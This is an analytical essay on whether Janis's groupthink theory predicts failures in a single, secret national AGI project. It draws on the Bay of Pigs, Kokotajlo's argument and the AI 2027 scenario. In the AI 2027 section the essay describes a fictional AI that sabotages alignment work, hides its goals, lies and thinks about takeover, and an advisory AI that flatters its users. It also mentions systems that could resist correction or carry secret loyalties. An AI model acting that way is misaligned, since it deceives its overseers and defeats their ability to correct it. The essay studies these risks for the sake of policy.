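# Groupthink theory and the prospect of a consolidated AGI project

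## Janis's theory and the proposals for a single AGI project

Groupthink is a term in social psychology for what goes wrong when members of a small, close-knit group care more about agreeing with one another than about testing their plan. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, gave the word this meaning in 1971 and used it to explain several American policy disasters, including the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Managers, historians and journalists have since applied it to many bad decisions he never studied.

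The theory bears on artificial intelligence because several writers, and one commission that advises the US Congress, have proposed a single programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. In several versions, the programme would work in secret and race a foreign rival, and a few people at the top would decide whether its systems were safe. This looks much like the groups Janis wrote about, so a reader who trusts his theory may expect groupthink. A sceptic will answer that the evidence for the theory is too thin to support a forecast about a project nobody has built. A third view is that the risk depends very little on secrecy or rivalry and almost entirely on how the leader runs meetings and what procedure the group has to follow. Choosing among these views requires knowing fairly exactly what Janis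 claimed and what the proposals would set up.

### The word and its two authors

William H. Whyte, a journalist at *Fortune* magazine, coined "groupthink" in 1952. He meant a "rationalized conformity", an openly held philosophy that a group's values are right and good as well as useful. He was criticizing American management, which he thought had subordinated individuals to committees.

Janis took up the word nineteen years later without citing Whyte. He modelled it on the newspeak of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and wanted it to sound sinister. Early in his career he had studied how extreme stress affected the closeness of groups of American soldiers, and threat and closeness remained central to his later work. His first article on groupthink appeared in *Psychology Today*, a magazine for the general public. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research,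 attributes some of the theory's early popularity to the choice of magazine and to Janis's gift for catchy terms. His book *Victims of Groupthink* followed in 1972, and he published a revised and enlarged edition, *Groupthink*, in 1982.

In his 1971 article, Janis argued that the more friendliness and team spirit a group of policy-makers has, the greater the danger that agreement will replace independent thought. But in his books, he held that closeness leads to groupthink only when there is also a fault in how the group is organised or a situation that puts its members under strain. In the finished model, certain conditions produce a push for agreement, which causes recognisable symptoms. A group with those symptoms makes its decision badly, and a badly made decision is more likely to end in failure.

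### From seven conditions to a bad outcome

Janis named seven antecedent conditions, the circumstances that make groupthink likely:

1. Cohesion: the members value the group and strongly wish to belong to it.
2. Insulation: the group deliberates apart from outside experts and critics.
3. Directive leadership: the leader makes a preferred option known early and steers the group towards it. Janis wrote of a lack of impartial leadership, and some later researchers call it promotional leadership.
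4. No methodical procedure: nothing obliges the group to search for options and compare them in an orderly way.
5. Members of like background and ideology: they start from the same assumptions, so nobody in the room finds those assumptions odd.
6. Stress from an external threat: a rival, a deadline or a danger presses on the group, and the members see little hope of a better answer than the one the leader favours.
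7. Low self-esteem: the members have temporarily lost confidence, because of a recent failure, a task that seems beyond them, or a choice in which every option looks morally wrong.

Janis classed insulation, directive leadership, missing procedures and similarity among members as structural faults in how a group is set up. He called stress and low self-esteem the "provocative situational context."

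Together the conditions lead to concurrence-seeking, a push for agreement that is the model's central mechanism. Members of a close group under strain draw reassurance from one another, and an open quarrel would threaten that reassurance. So, without being ordered to, they look for grounds to agree, usually with whatever the leader seems to want, and look less hard for grounds to object. Esser observes that Janis seems to have had mainly internalisation in mind, where members come to believe the shared view in private, rather than compliance, where they only go along in public. The difference matters in practice because a private conversation might bring out the doubts of a member who merely complies, while a member who has internalised the view has no doubts left to report.

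Eight symptoms indicate that concurrence-seeking has taken over. Janis sorted them into three types, the first of which is the group's overestimation of itself. An illusion of invulnerability makes members too optimistic and too willing to take risks. An unquestioned belief in the group's own morality lets them ignore the ethics of what they are about to do.

The next type is closed-mindedness. Members explain away warnings that should make them reconsider, which Janis called collective rationalisation, and they stereotype their opponents as too evil to negotiate with or too weak and stupid to resist.

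The remaining four symptoms are pressures towards uniformity. Members keep their doubts to themselves (self-censorship). They take silence for consent and so believe that everyone agrees (the illusion of unanimity). They pressure anyone who disagrees and treat the disagreement as disloyalty (direct pressure on dissenters). Some members appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep troubling information from the leader and the group.

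A group with most of these symptoms will, on Janis's account, show seven decision defects:

1. It considers too few alternatives.
2. It does not think through its objectives, including the values that the choice puts at stake.
3. It does not examine the risks of the favoured plan.
4. It does not go back to options that it rejected early on.
5. It searches poorly for information.
6. It dwells on the facts that suit the plan and passes over the others.
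7. It prepares no fallback in case the plan fails.

An invented example may make the order clearer. A minister and six longtime colleagues must decide whether to fill a new reservoir before the rainy season. The minister opens by saying she would like to go ahead, and the engineers who inspected the dam are not in the room. One colleague has heard about a crack in the wall, but the others look content, so he keeps quiet, and they take his silence for agreement. An aide has a worried letter from the chief engineer and decides not to bother the minister with it. The group never discusses what a breach would do to the town below, and it makes no plan for emptying the reservoir quickly. The minister's stated preference, the engineers' absence and the deadline came first, then the symptoms (silence taken for agreement and the withheld letter), then the defects (the unexamined risk and the lack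 of an emergency plan).

Janis argued that groupthink makes a group more likely to fail, but such a group could get lucky, and a group that decides carefully may still meet with disaster. He also did not attribute all bad group decisions to groupthink. Ignorance, haste, rivalry between departments and misjudgment can produce the same result, even in a group whose members dislike one another.

### How Janis built the model

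Janis compared failures with successes. His 1972 book examined four fiascoes, which Esser summarises. In 1941 Admiral Kimmel and his advisers at Pearl Harbor concentrated on training and neglected defence, despite warnings of a possible Japanese surprise attack. In 1950 President Truman and his advisers widened the Korean War by sending troops across the 38th parallel into the North. President Kennedy and his advisers approved the Bay of Pigs landing, which failed in 1961. President Johnson and his advisers escalated the war in Vietnam through a series of decisions between 1964 and 1967.

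Janis compared these fiascoes with two decisions he judged well made. One was the Marshall Plan, the aid programme through which the United States helped avert economic collapse in Europe after the Second World War. The other was Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, which involved many of the advisers who had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Janis built his model from the features he found in the fiascoes but not in the successes. Researchers describe the careful search and appraisal he saw in the successes as vigilant.

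Janis's list of conditions for groupthink grew as he added cases. In 1972 he had four: cohesion, insulation, lack of impartial leadership and lack of methodical procedure. The 1982 edition added the Watergate affair, in which President Nixon and his aides covered up the White House's part in a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters. From this case Janis inferred two more conditions, similarity among members and stress from an external threat. He added low self-esteem last but did not find it in the Watergate group. He found seven of the eight symptoms there (all but belief in the group's morality) and all seven defects, and he considered the cover-up his best example.

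Watergate also set off an early dispute about the meaning of cohesion. Bertram Raven analysed the Nixon group in 1974 and found little team spirit or mutual liking in it. He found that loyalty to Nixon and a strong wish to be on the inside held the men together. According to Esser, Janis replied that Raven had studied twelve men, while the real decisions lay with five (Nixon, Haldeman, Ehrlichman, Dean and Colson), who got on well enough at the time. Both men could call the group cohesive, but in different senses, so anyone asking whether a future group will be cohesive has to say first whether that means its members like each other or badly want to stay in.

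These seven cases are limited evidence for Janis's theory. He derived the conditions for groupthink from the cases, so the cases cannot independently test them. He also knew how each decision had turned out before he described how the group behaved, and knowing that a group was wrong makes it easy to see its members as closed-minded. Watergate was a partial exception because he analysed it more systematically and had already identified the symptoms, but he then changed the model to fit it.

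### AGI, alignment and the single project

Janis studied groups that worked in the White House or at a naval headquarters. The group that would run a single AGI project does not exist, so one has to infer its structure from the proposals, which differ more than their slogans suggest.

AGI, as above, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Writers often use "superintelligence" for the stage beyond it, AI much smarter than any human, though the US government now uses "super intelligence" more loosely. Alignment means that an AI system has the goals and limits its makers intend. It is hard to establish because developers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so nobody can look up its goals in the code. Developers have to infer them from its behaviour in tests and from what they can make out of its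 inner workings, and a system may behave well in a test for reasons that do not hold outside it.

A consolidated AGI project is a single national or international programme that replaces the competing developers of the most capable AI systems. The best-known American call for something similar came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress every year. It recommended that Congress set up and fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. The government would sign multi-year contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the AI industry's supplies a top priority rating. However, funding several companies would not by itself merge them.

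Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further that June in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays on the future of AI. He forecast that the leading American laboratories would "voluntarily" merge into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, modeled on the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also argues that no company can keep its work safe from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, and that a race between companies would lead some of them to neglect safety.

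"CERN for AI" is a looser label. CERN is the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. Supporters of a "CERN for AI", many of them in Europe, have used the term for anything from a shared computing centre for academics to a guarded international laboratory for the most dangerous research. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, so a secure "CERN for AI" would share its method of funding but little of its openness.

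In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Others have proposed a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners ran the first global satellite network. The United States would lead the project and share control with its allies.

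Only some of these proposals would create a single AGI project. Aschenbrenner's merger and the MAGIC plan would each leave one developer at the frontier, while the Commission's contracts or an academic CERN would add a large public effort to the companies that already compete. Groupthink is most a concern with the first two, because a single developer would have no peer with a comparable system to check its conclusions against.

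### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody has set up a consolidated project, and several companies still compete at the frontier. In late November, the newsletter writer thezvi compared Google's new Gemini Neon with OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in *AI #196*, and reported that users ranked them differently depending on the job. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), published in *Foreign Affairs* in December, assumes that private firms and academics will continue to make most of the discoveries outside government.

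Washington has nevertheless moved closer to the companies because of an accident in July, when OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that afterwards more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of slower gains in capability.

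On 29 September the leading companies signed a White House accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, they agreed to set up strong internal controls and internal teams to run them, work with independent external auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

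The latest step came on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Each company still makes the decisions about its own systems, with some outside review.

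Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the 4 October announcement that Clayton, who heads the US intelligence agencies, would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The name does not mean that the government is building superintelligence, because an order Trump signed on 29 September directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains. The force coordinates federal policy and the government's contacts with companies and the public, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory.

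According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Super Intelligence Force's other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The force answers to the president and his chief of staff. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted its charter by mid-October, and Stan (2026) described it telling laboratories to report incidents in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government, so the report should arrive in February 2027.

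The Justice Department has since announced a task force of its own. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the task force's job as coordinating prosecutions and civil cases that involve AI. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research, comes closest to pooling resources. According to Townhall, several developers have committed computing power worth $2.4 billion to it, but the programme does not aim to build AGI.

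Ackerman (2026) advocates public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he writes that every technological revolution brings demands for central control and that the argument for it never changes. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison itself is misdirecting AI policy.

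 Gibbons is a useful counterweight to the Commission, whose recommendation leans on that comparison.

Congress could create a single AGI project by law, and the elections of November 2026 have changed its make-up. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. Wiblin's plan is for binding safety rules, which Trump opposes. Trump might prefer a programme to beat China to AGI, though he has shown no sign of wanting to merge the AI companies.

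An international project looks further off. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

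Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has come true so far. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI systems hacking on their own, to turn Washington's attention to AI around 2026 or 2027. AI systems have since hacked on their own, and an intelligence chief now leads the federal AI effort. The laboratories have not merged, but the dates he gave for a merger have not passed.

### The decision at issue

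Whoever builds AGI, a few people will have to judge whether a system is aligned well enough to train further or to use. This report calls them the decision group. In late 2026 each company trying to build AGI has its own decision group, while a consolidated project would have only one.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines an AGI project that has to decide whether to delay. Some of the alignment measurements are ambiguous, and the staff no longer quite understand the system. It might be fine, but there are signs that the next generation could go wrong. A three-month delay would give them more confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a government project because he thinks companies would handle this situation worse, but he says he is not confident the government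 would handle it well.

Deciding whether to start the next run differs from most of the decisions that Janis studied. Truman's and Johnson's advisers were deciding what to do about an enemy, while this group would first have to settle a factual question about a machine. Its members would have test results and intelligence reports, and a leader would be waiting for their answer. A closer parallel is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, to which several later researchers in Esser's review applied Janis's model. Managers there also had to interpret uncertain technical evidence under time pressure. But the result of a shuttle launch is known within minutes, whereas a misaligned system might behave well for months while its makers were watching, and the group might take each week without incident as proof that it had been right.

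## The case that a secret AGI project would fall into groupthink

The Bay of Pigs is the closest of Janis's cases to the decision an AGI project would face. A few people met in secret to judge a plan that specialists had drawn up, and most of them could not check the details themselves. The specialists wanted to go ahead, and they also answered the group's questions about the risks. People who expect groupthink in a secret AGI project expect something similar to happen there.

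### The Bay of Pigs as Janis told it

The CIA began planning an invasion of Cuba in 1960, and President Eisenhower left the final decision to his successor, John F. Kennedy. The agency first briefed Kennedy on 18 November 1960, when he was president-elect (Laykó 2017). He heard the plan again on 28 January 1961, eight days after taking office, and approved further work on it. His advisers met repeatedly until April. A brigade of Cuban exiles landed on 17 April and was beaten by the 19th. *Lessons Unlearned* (Warner 1998) describes the CIA officers who planned the assault gathering around a radio in Washington while the brigade's commander, with Castro's tanks approaching, reported that he had nothing left to fight with.

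After the Bay of Pigs invasion, Kennedy asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" In *Groupthink*, his first article on the subject, Janis ruled out stupidity as the explanation. He thought few American governments had ever assembled so much talent. Kennedy's advisers included Dean Rusk at the State Department, Robert McNamara at Defense, Douglas Dillon at the Treasury, the attorney general Robert Kennedy, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, also sat in on their meetings.

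He illustrated seven of his eight symptoms with this group, and used Vietnam and Pearl Harbor to illustrate collective rationalisation. The members showed an illusion of invulnerability by assuming that the United States could hide its part in the invasion, even after news of the plan began to leak. They stereotyped Castro as too weak to repel a small brigade and not clever enough to put down an uprising. Their belief in their own morality showed mainly in what they didn't discuss. Kennedy invited Senator J. William Fulbright to tell the group about his misgivings, then moved to the next item without asking what anyone thought of them.

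Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else in the room, but he let CIA officials rebut each doubt immediately and never asked whether others shared it. When he called for votes at the crucial meeting, he passed over Schlesinger, whose objections he already knew from a memorandum. Schlesinger censored himself in the meetings and later regretted raising only "a few timid questions". He remembered a "curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". The consensus was an illusion, because Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held widely different assumptions about the plan.

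Janis identified Robert Kennedy and Rusk as mindguards. Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that "the President has made up his mind. Don't push it any further". Rusk knew that his own deputy, his intelligence chief and the head of the US Information Agency strongly objected, but he did not pass their objections on to the group.

The plan rested on six assumptions that turned out to be wrong. The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes, lists them from Janis's book, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare set most of them beside the evidence that the planners and advisers overlooked:

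- Nobody would learn that the United States was behind the landing. The press had already covered the exiles' training.
- Obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack.
- The exiles' morale was high, and they would not need American troops. The CIA had lied to them and put down a mutiny.
- Castro's army was weak. The State Department and British intelligence had evidence that it was not.
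- The landing would set off uprisings. The State Department's Cuba desk and a poll of Cubans gave reason to doubt it.
- If the landing failed, the brigade could escape to the mountains. Nobody had looked at a map.

Janis granted that much of the blame belonged to faulty intelligence. But he criticized the advisers because none of them questioned the CIA's planners about these assumptions, several of which someone elsewhere in the government could have corrected.

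### Kramer's reading of the archives

Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, re-examined both cases using declassified records, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He concluded that the advisers' wish to stay close mattered much less than Janis had argued, and that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences. Each wanted above all to avoid a loss that would damage his reputation. Kramer allowed that both decisions may have been seriously flawed, but he attributed the flaws to political psychology rather than small-group psychology.

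If Kramer is right, better-run meetings might not have prevented the mistake, because Kennedy would have wanted a politically tolerable plan whoever advised him. Laykó's chronology fits this reading, since political considerations led to an order on 11 March 1961 for alternatives to the CIA's original plan, a landing at the town of Trinidad. Gleijeses (1995) also looked beyond the group, using newly declassified documents and interviews, and concluded that the operation went ahead because the CIA and the White House wrongly assumed that they were "speaking the same language". A month after the invasion, Schlesinger, Janis's chief witness, wrote to Kennedy about how Britain kept its secret service under "continuous policy control", according to the National Security Archive (2026). However, Kennedy had asked him to study the British system, so the memo does not prove that Schlesinger thought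 the meetings were sound.

Janis's defenders can reply that he knew about the politics. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, he listed political calculations in the official explanation of the failure, alongside secrecy and a new administration's reliance on an old bureaucracy, and he still thought a group explanation was needed. His defenders can also say that politics explains why Kennedy wanted a different landing but not why nobody noticed that the change made escape harder, because the Bay of Pigs is much farther than Trinidad from the Escambray mountains. A president afraid of a humiliating defeat had good reason to ask how the men would get out.

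Gleijeses's finding can also be used to defend the groupthink account, because two parties who wrongly believe that they agree are under something like an illusion of unanimity. But officials who hardly know each other can misunderstand one another just as badly, so the finding does not show that closeness was the cause. Bertram Raven, who had disputed how cohesive Nixon's circle was, still gave a group explanation of both cases in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998), proposing that each group had a "runaway norm". Beckner, in *Decision-Making during Crisis*, a thesis on the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Vietnam, found that the cases with more groupthink tended to have poorer decision processes. This supports the theory less than it may seem to, because Janis had built his model on the same three cases, and some signs of groupthink, such as withheld warnings,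 are close to being signs of a poor process.

Kramer's challenge is more about why the advisers kept quiet than whether they did. Schlesinger's silence is a problem for Janis's explanation because it looks more like compliance than internalisation. He put his objections in writing and then chose to hold back in meetings. The advisers had also served together under Kennedy for less than three months, which is not long to form the kind of bond Janis had in mind.

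The Bay of Pigs is therefore good evidence that able people who meet in secret can leave a plan's main assumptions unexamined, but it does little to show that their closeness was the cause. The cause matters less for a forecast about AGI, because a president who had staked his reputation on beating China to AGI would have much the same political reasons to avoid bad news.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

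Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed argument of this kind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He writes about a leading company that works with the White House, a looser arrangement than a formal national project, but a consolidated project would share nearly every feature that worries him.

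He starts from the claim that the existence of AGI would stay secret for some months. He guesses that companies already typically take three to nine months to announce a frontier capability after it first appears internally. He expects leaders to wait longer with AGI while they use it to automate their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up, or being shut down. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because its leaders thought Congress might cut off its funding.

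Kokotajlo expects that, with this much secrecy, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the latest systems can do. A few dozen people would be responsible for aligning those systems and finding out whether they had succeeded.

A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would judge what those people reported, deciding which concerns to take seriously and which remedies were too burdensome. In Kokotajlo's examples, they would face questions such as whether the system was only pretending to have the goals its makers intended, and whether to accept delay, expense and a less capable system for a redesign that might let researchers follow its reasoning. He also imagines how people would talk themselves out of worrying: "It seems to be behaving nicely so far… probably it's fine, right?"

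Kokotajlo expects the company to bring in the White House even if its leaders' motives are bad. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might close it down, while one who already shares the secret will regard the whistleblower as a traitor. But the president lacks the expertise to assess a safety case, and every outside expert brought in is another person who might leak. So Kokotajlo predicts that the White House will consult very few experts, and that the group will settle questions as grave as whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

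Under these circumstances, he thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system, more capable than humans, that the people in charge believe is aligned. Some alignment failures are harmless enough for developers to find and fix. Others lead the system to hide the fault or resist correction, and one such failure could be catastrophic once a very capable system has broad access and responsibilities. The people in charge would also want to believe that the methods they had approved were sound.

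Kokotajlo says he is "not confident" in this argument, though he is more confident in it than in any particular policy, including the public reporting he recommends as a remedy. His forecast also depends on AGI being possible to hide, and he concedes that it might not be if, for instance, training required millions of conversations with customers. He gives rough odds for the different kinds of misalignment when "forced to guess", but they add up to 95 percent and their labels do not match his own list, so they are little use as a forecast. He has also changed his mind on the main point. He used to think that openness would make the race worse, but he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can regardless and China to learn most of the secrets by spying.

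Kokotajlo explains why few people would hear a warning, and Janis adds a reason why those few might not act on it. In his account of Johnson's White House, Janis borrowed from the historian James Thomson the idea of a "domesticated" dissenter, whom the group welcomed as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the assumptions behind earlier decisions. Johnson greeted one such dissenter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A safety team with security clearances could easily end up in this position, free to dispute a test result but not to ask whether the project should go on. Janis also admitted that one of his remedies, having outside groups evaluate the same policy, might increase the risk of leaks. Kokotajlo expects the White House to keep experts out for fear of leaks.

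### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and two colleagues (2025) turn this argument into a story in *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. They call the story a best guess, not a recommendation.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain narrows the range of opinion inside the company well before the crisis. A defence contract requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will leak. Those who remain think that their methods seem to work and that "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying". OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the institute hears nothing. The company's leaders also begin to consult an AI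 system, Agent-3, on strategy. Its answers to contested questions tend to match what the user already thinks. Janis had no AI advisers to consider, but one that flatters its users could make an insulated group feel that it had sought an outside opinion.

By September 2027 the company has a more capable system, Agent-4. It does better at some alignment research when testers add random noise to its workings, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also find it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. The safety team asks the leadership to suspend Agent-4. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

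Then somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would lose the American lead. The chief executive "feigns neutrality" and proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at nearly full speed. In Janis's terms this is directive leadership, even though the chief executive appears to have no preference.

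The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which *AI 2027* describes as "quintupling total expertise, and decreasing groupthink". The new researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and gather enough evidence to shut the system down. In the other, the project keeps racing, and Kokotajlo cites this ending to illustrate how misalignment could go unnoticed.

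The committee does not behave like one of Janis's groups. It hears both sides and splits almost evenly, so there is no illusion of unanimity. After the government merges the rival companies into the project, the scenario describes the project's leaders as people with big egos and "more than their share of conflicts". The failures that do resemble groupthink come before the hearing, when the company removes likely dissenters and asks the remaining ones to prove their case. The story also depends heavily on the leak, because without it the decision would have stayed with leaders who had already hesitated to act. The scenario is evidence of what its authors find plausible, not an independent case that supports Janis's theory.

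The story's assumption that one American company dominates is also dated. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and imagines two strong rivals only a month behind OpenBrain.

### Fewer outsiders who could object

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists several effects of merging Western developers into one project, including that fewer people would have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A university researcher may have the skill to find a fault but no access to the system and no commercial reason to spend months looking. A competitor with a similar system has the skill and a strong motive, and may also publish safety research to look more responsible.

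Forethought's main worry about a merger is concentrated power. The loss of these critics matters partly because a single project could more easily give its AI systems secret loyalties to a few people without anyone finding out. Forethought calls the overall effect of centralising very unclear, though its best guess is "probably net bad". A merger would remove the race between Western companies, and with it one source of pressure on the people who judge safety. But Forethought thinks pausing at the crucial time might be politically harder if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

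### Which steps need Janis

Most steps of this argument match one of Janis's conditions, but a step can match a condition without depending on his theory. The table shows which steps match a condition and which depend on the theory.

| Step | Nearest condition | Does the step need the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders keep AGI secret for months | Insulation | No. Fear of rivals, regulators and the public is reason enough. |
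| A few dozen vetted staff check alignment | Similarity among members | No. Fewer people find fewer faults, even if they argue freely. |
| A few leaders and officials decide which warnings count | No methodical procedure | No, as long as no rule obliges them to answer a warning. |
| The president takes the project's side against whistleblowers | Directive leadership | Partly. Fear of punishment can silence staff, but Janis would expect silence without it. |
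| Officials keep outside experts away as leak risks | Insulation | No. |
| A Chinese rival is close behind | External threat | Partly. Haste cuts testing short in any group, but only Janis links threat to a push for agreement. |
| No other Western developer can check the result | Insulation | No. |
| The group settles on "aligned" and stops looking | Cohesion | Yes, if the members' wish to agree is the cause. No, if each has private reasons to hope. |

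Cohesion appears only in the last row, and neither Kokotajlo nor Forethought claims that the group would be close-knit. Nothing in the argument corresponds to low self-esteem. So Kokotajlo could be right even if Janis was wrong about how groups fail, which matters because Janis's theory has done poorly in tests. A few hurried people with incomplete evidence and a strong interest in one answer can make a terrible mistake without being close.

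The theory matters more for choosing remedies. More cleared researchers and a private channel for doubts would help if the trouble is only that too few people look at the evidence. But if Janis is right about internalisation, neither would help for long, and even a project with a large safety staff and managers willing to hear concerns could miss the problem.

These writers rarely use the word "groupthink." *AI 2027* mentions in passing that outside researchers reduce it, but doesn't cite Janis or go through his conditions. Kokotajlo's own post makes nearly the whole argument without the word, and Forethought makes its point about missing critics without it too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal ways to dissent and a board with binding authority, which would answer Janis's worry and Kokotajlo's equally well. The claim that a secret AGI project would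 be a textbook case of groupthink is therefore mostly a reader's inference, drawn by applying Janis's list to arguments about secrecy, expertise and power.

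## The case that groupthink theory cannot support a prediction

Anyone who applies Janis's list to an AGI project treats his seven conditions as risk factors, so that the more of them a project meets, the worse its prospects. Doctors can reason this way about heart disease because researchers followed large numbers of people, with and without each risk factor, and counted who fell ill. Nobody has done anything comparable for groupthink. Since 1980, critics, mostly psychologists and management scholars, have argued that the theory is too vague and too poorly tested to rely on, and some want researchers to abandon it.

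### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Janis began with disasters and worked back to the groups behind them. According to a McGraw Hill textbook page, the Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart concluded that Janis lost his objectivity by using this method, and 't Hart used much the same method in his own study of the 1940 German invasion of the Netherlands.

The management scholars Aldag and Fuller (1993) took the complaint further in *Beyond Fiasco*, arguing that a sample of failures cannot reveal what causes failure. Even if every failed group in a sample had a domineering leader, we would need to know how many successful groups had one too before concluding that such leaders cause failure. Janis's two successes cannot provide that comparison, because he also used them to build the model.

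Aldag and Fuller raise the problem of hindsight, citing research in which people who learned that a group had got poor results inferred that it had worked badly. Whether a short discussion looks hasty or decisive depends on whether the plan worked.

Hensley and Griffin tried to guard against this in their study of the 1977 decision by Kent State University's trustees to build a gymnasium annex on part of the site where National Guardsmen had shot students in 1970. As Esser describes their rules, they required at least two examples of each condition or symptom, never used one example twice, and dropped evidence that another source disputed. They still found all seven conditions and seven of the eight symptoms. Such rules stop a researcher from using a single anecdote to support several findings, but the researcher still knows the outcome of the decision.

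*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) reviews more than sixty articles and tabulates 17 case studies. Rose writes that all of them found evidence of groupthink, although his tables include one that concluded "not groupthink" and Kramer's study, which blamed politics. If a method nearly always finds groupthink, we learn little when it finds another case. *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (Aldag, 2022) lists the *Challenger* launch and the invasion of Iraq among the events that people have blamed on groupthink. In 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee used the word about the 2002 estimate that Iraq had banned weapons.

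### What the word means

Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt published the first thorough critique in 1980. They argued that half of Janis's symptoms have no connection with concurrence-seeking, the push for agreement that he thought produced them all. The members of a group may, for instance, think their enemy stupid or themselves morally upright because each of them thought so before they met. Longley and Pruitt held that each idea in a theory should follow from the one before, and in a line that McGraw Hill quotes, they complained that Janis had a "grab-bag of phenomena" that happened to go together in six cases.

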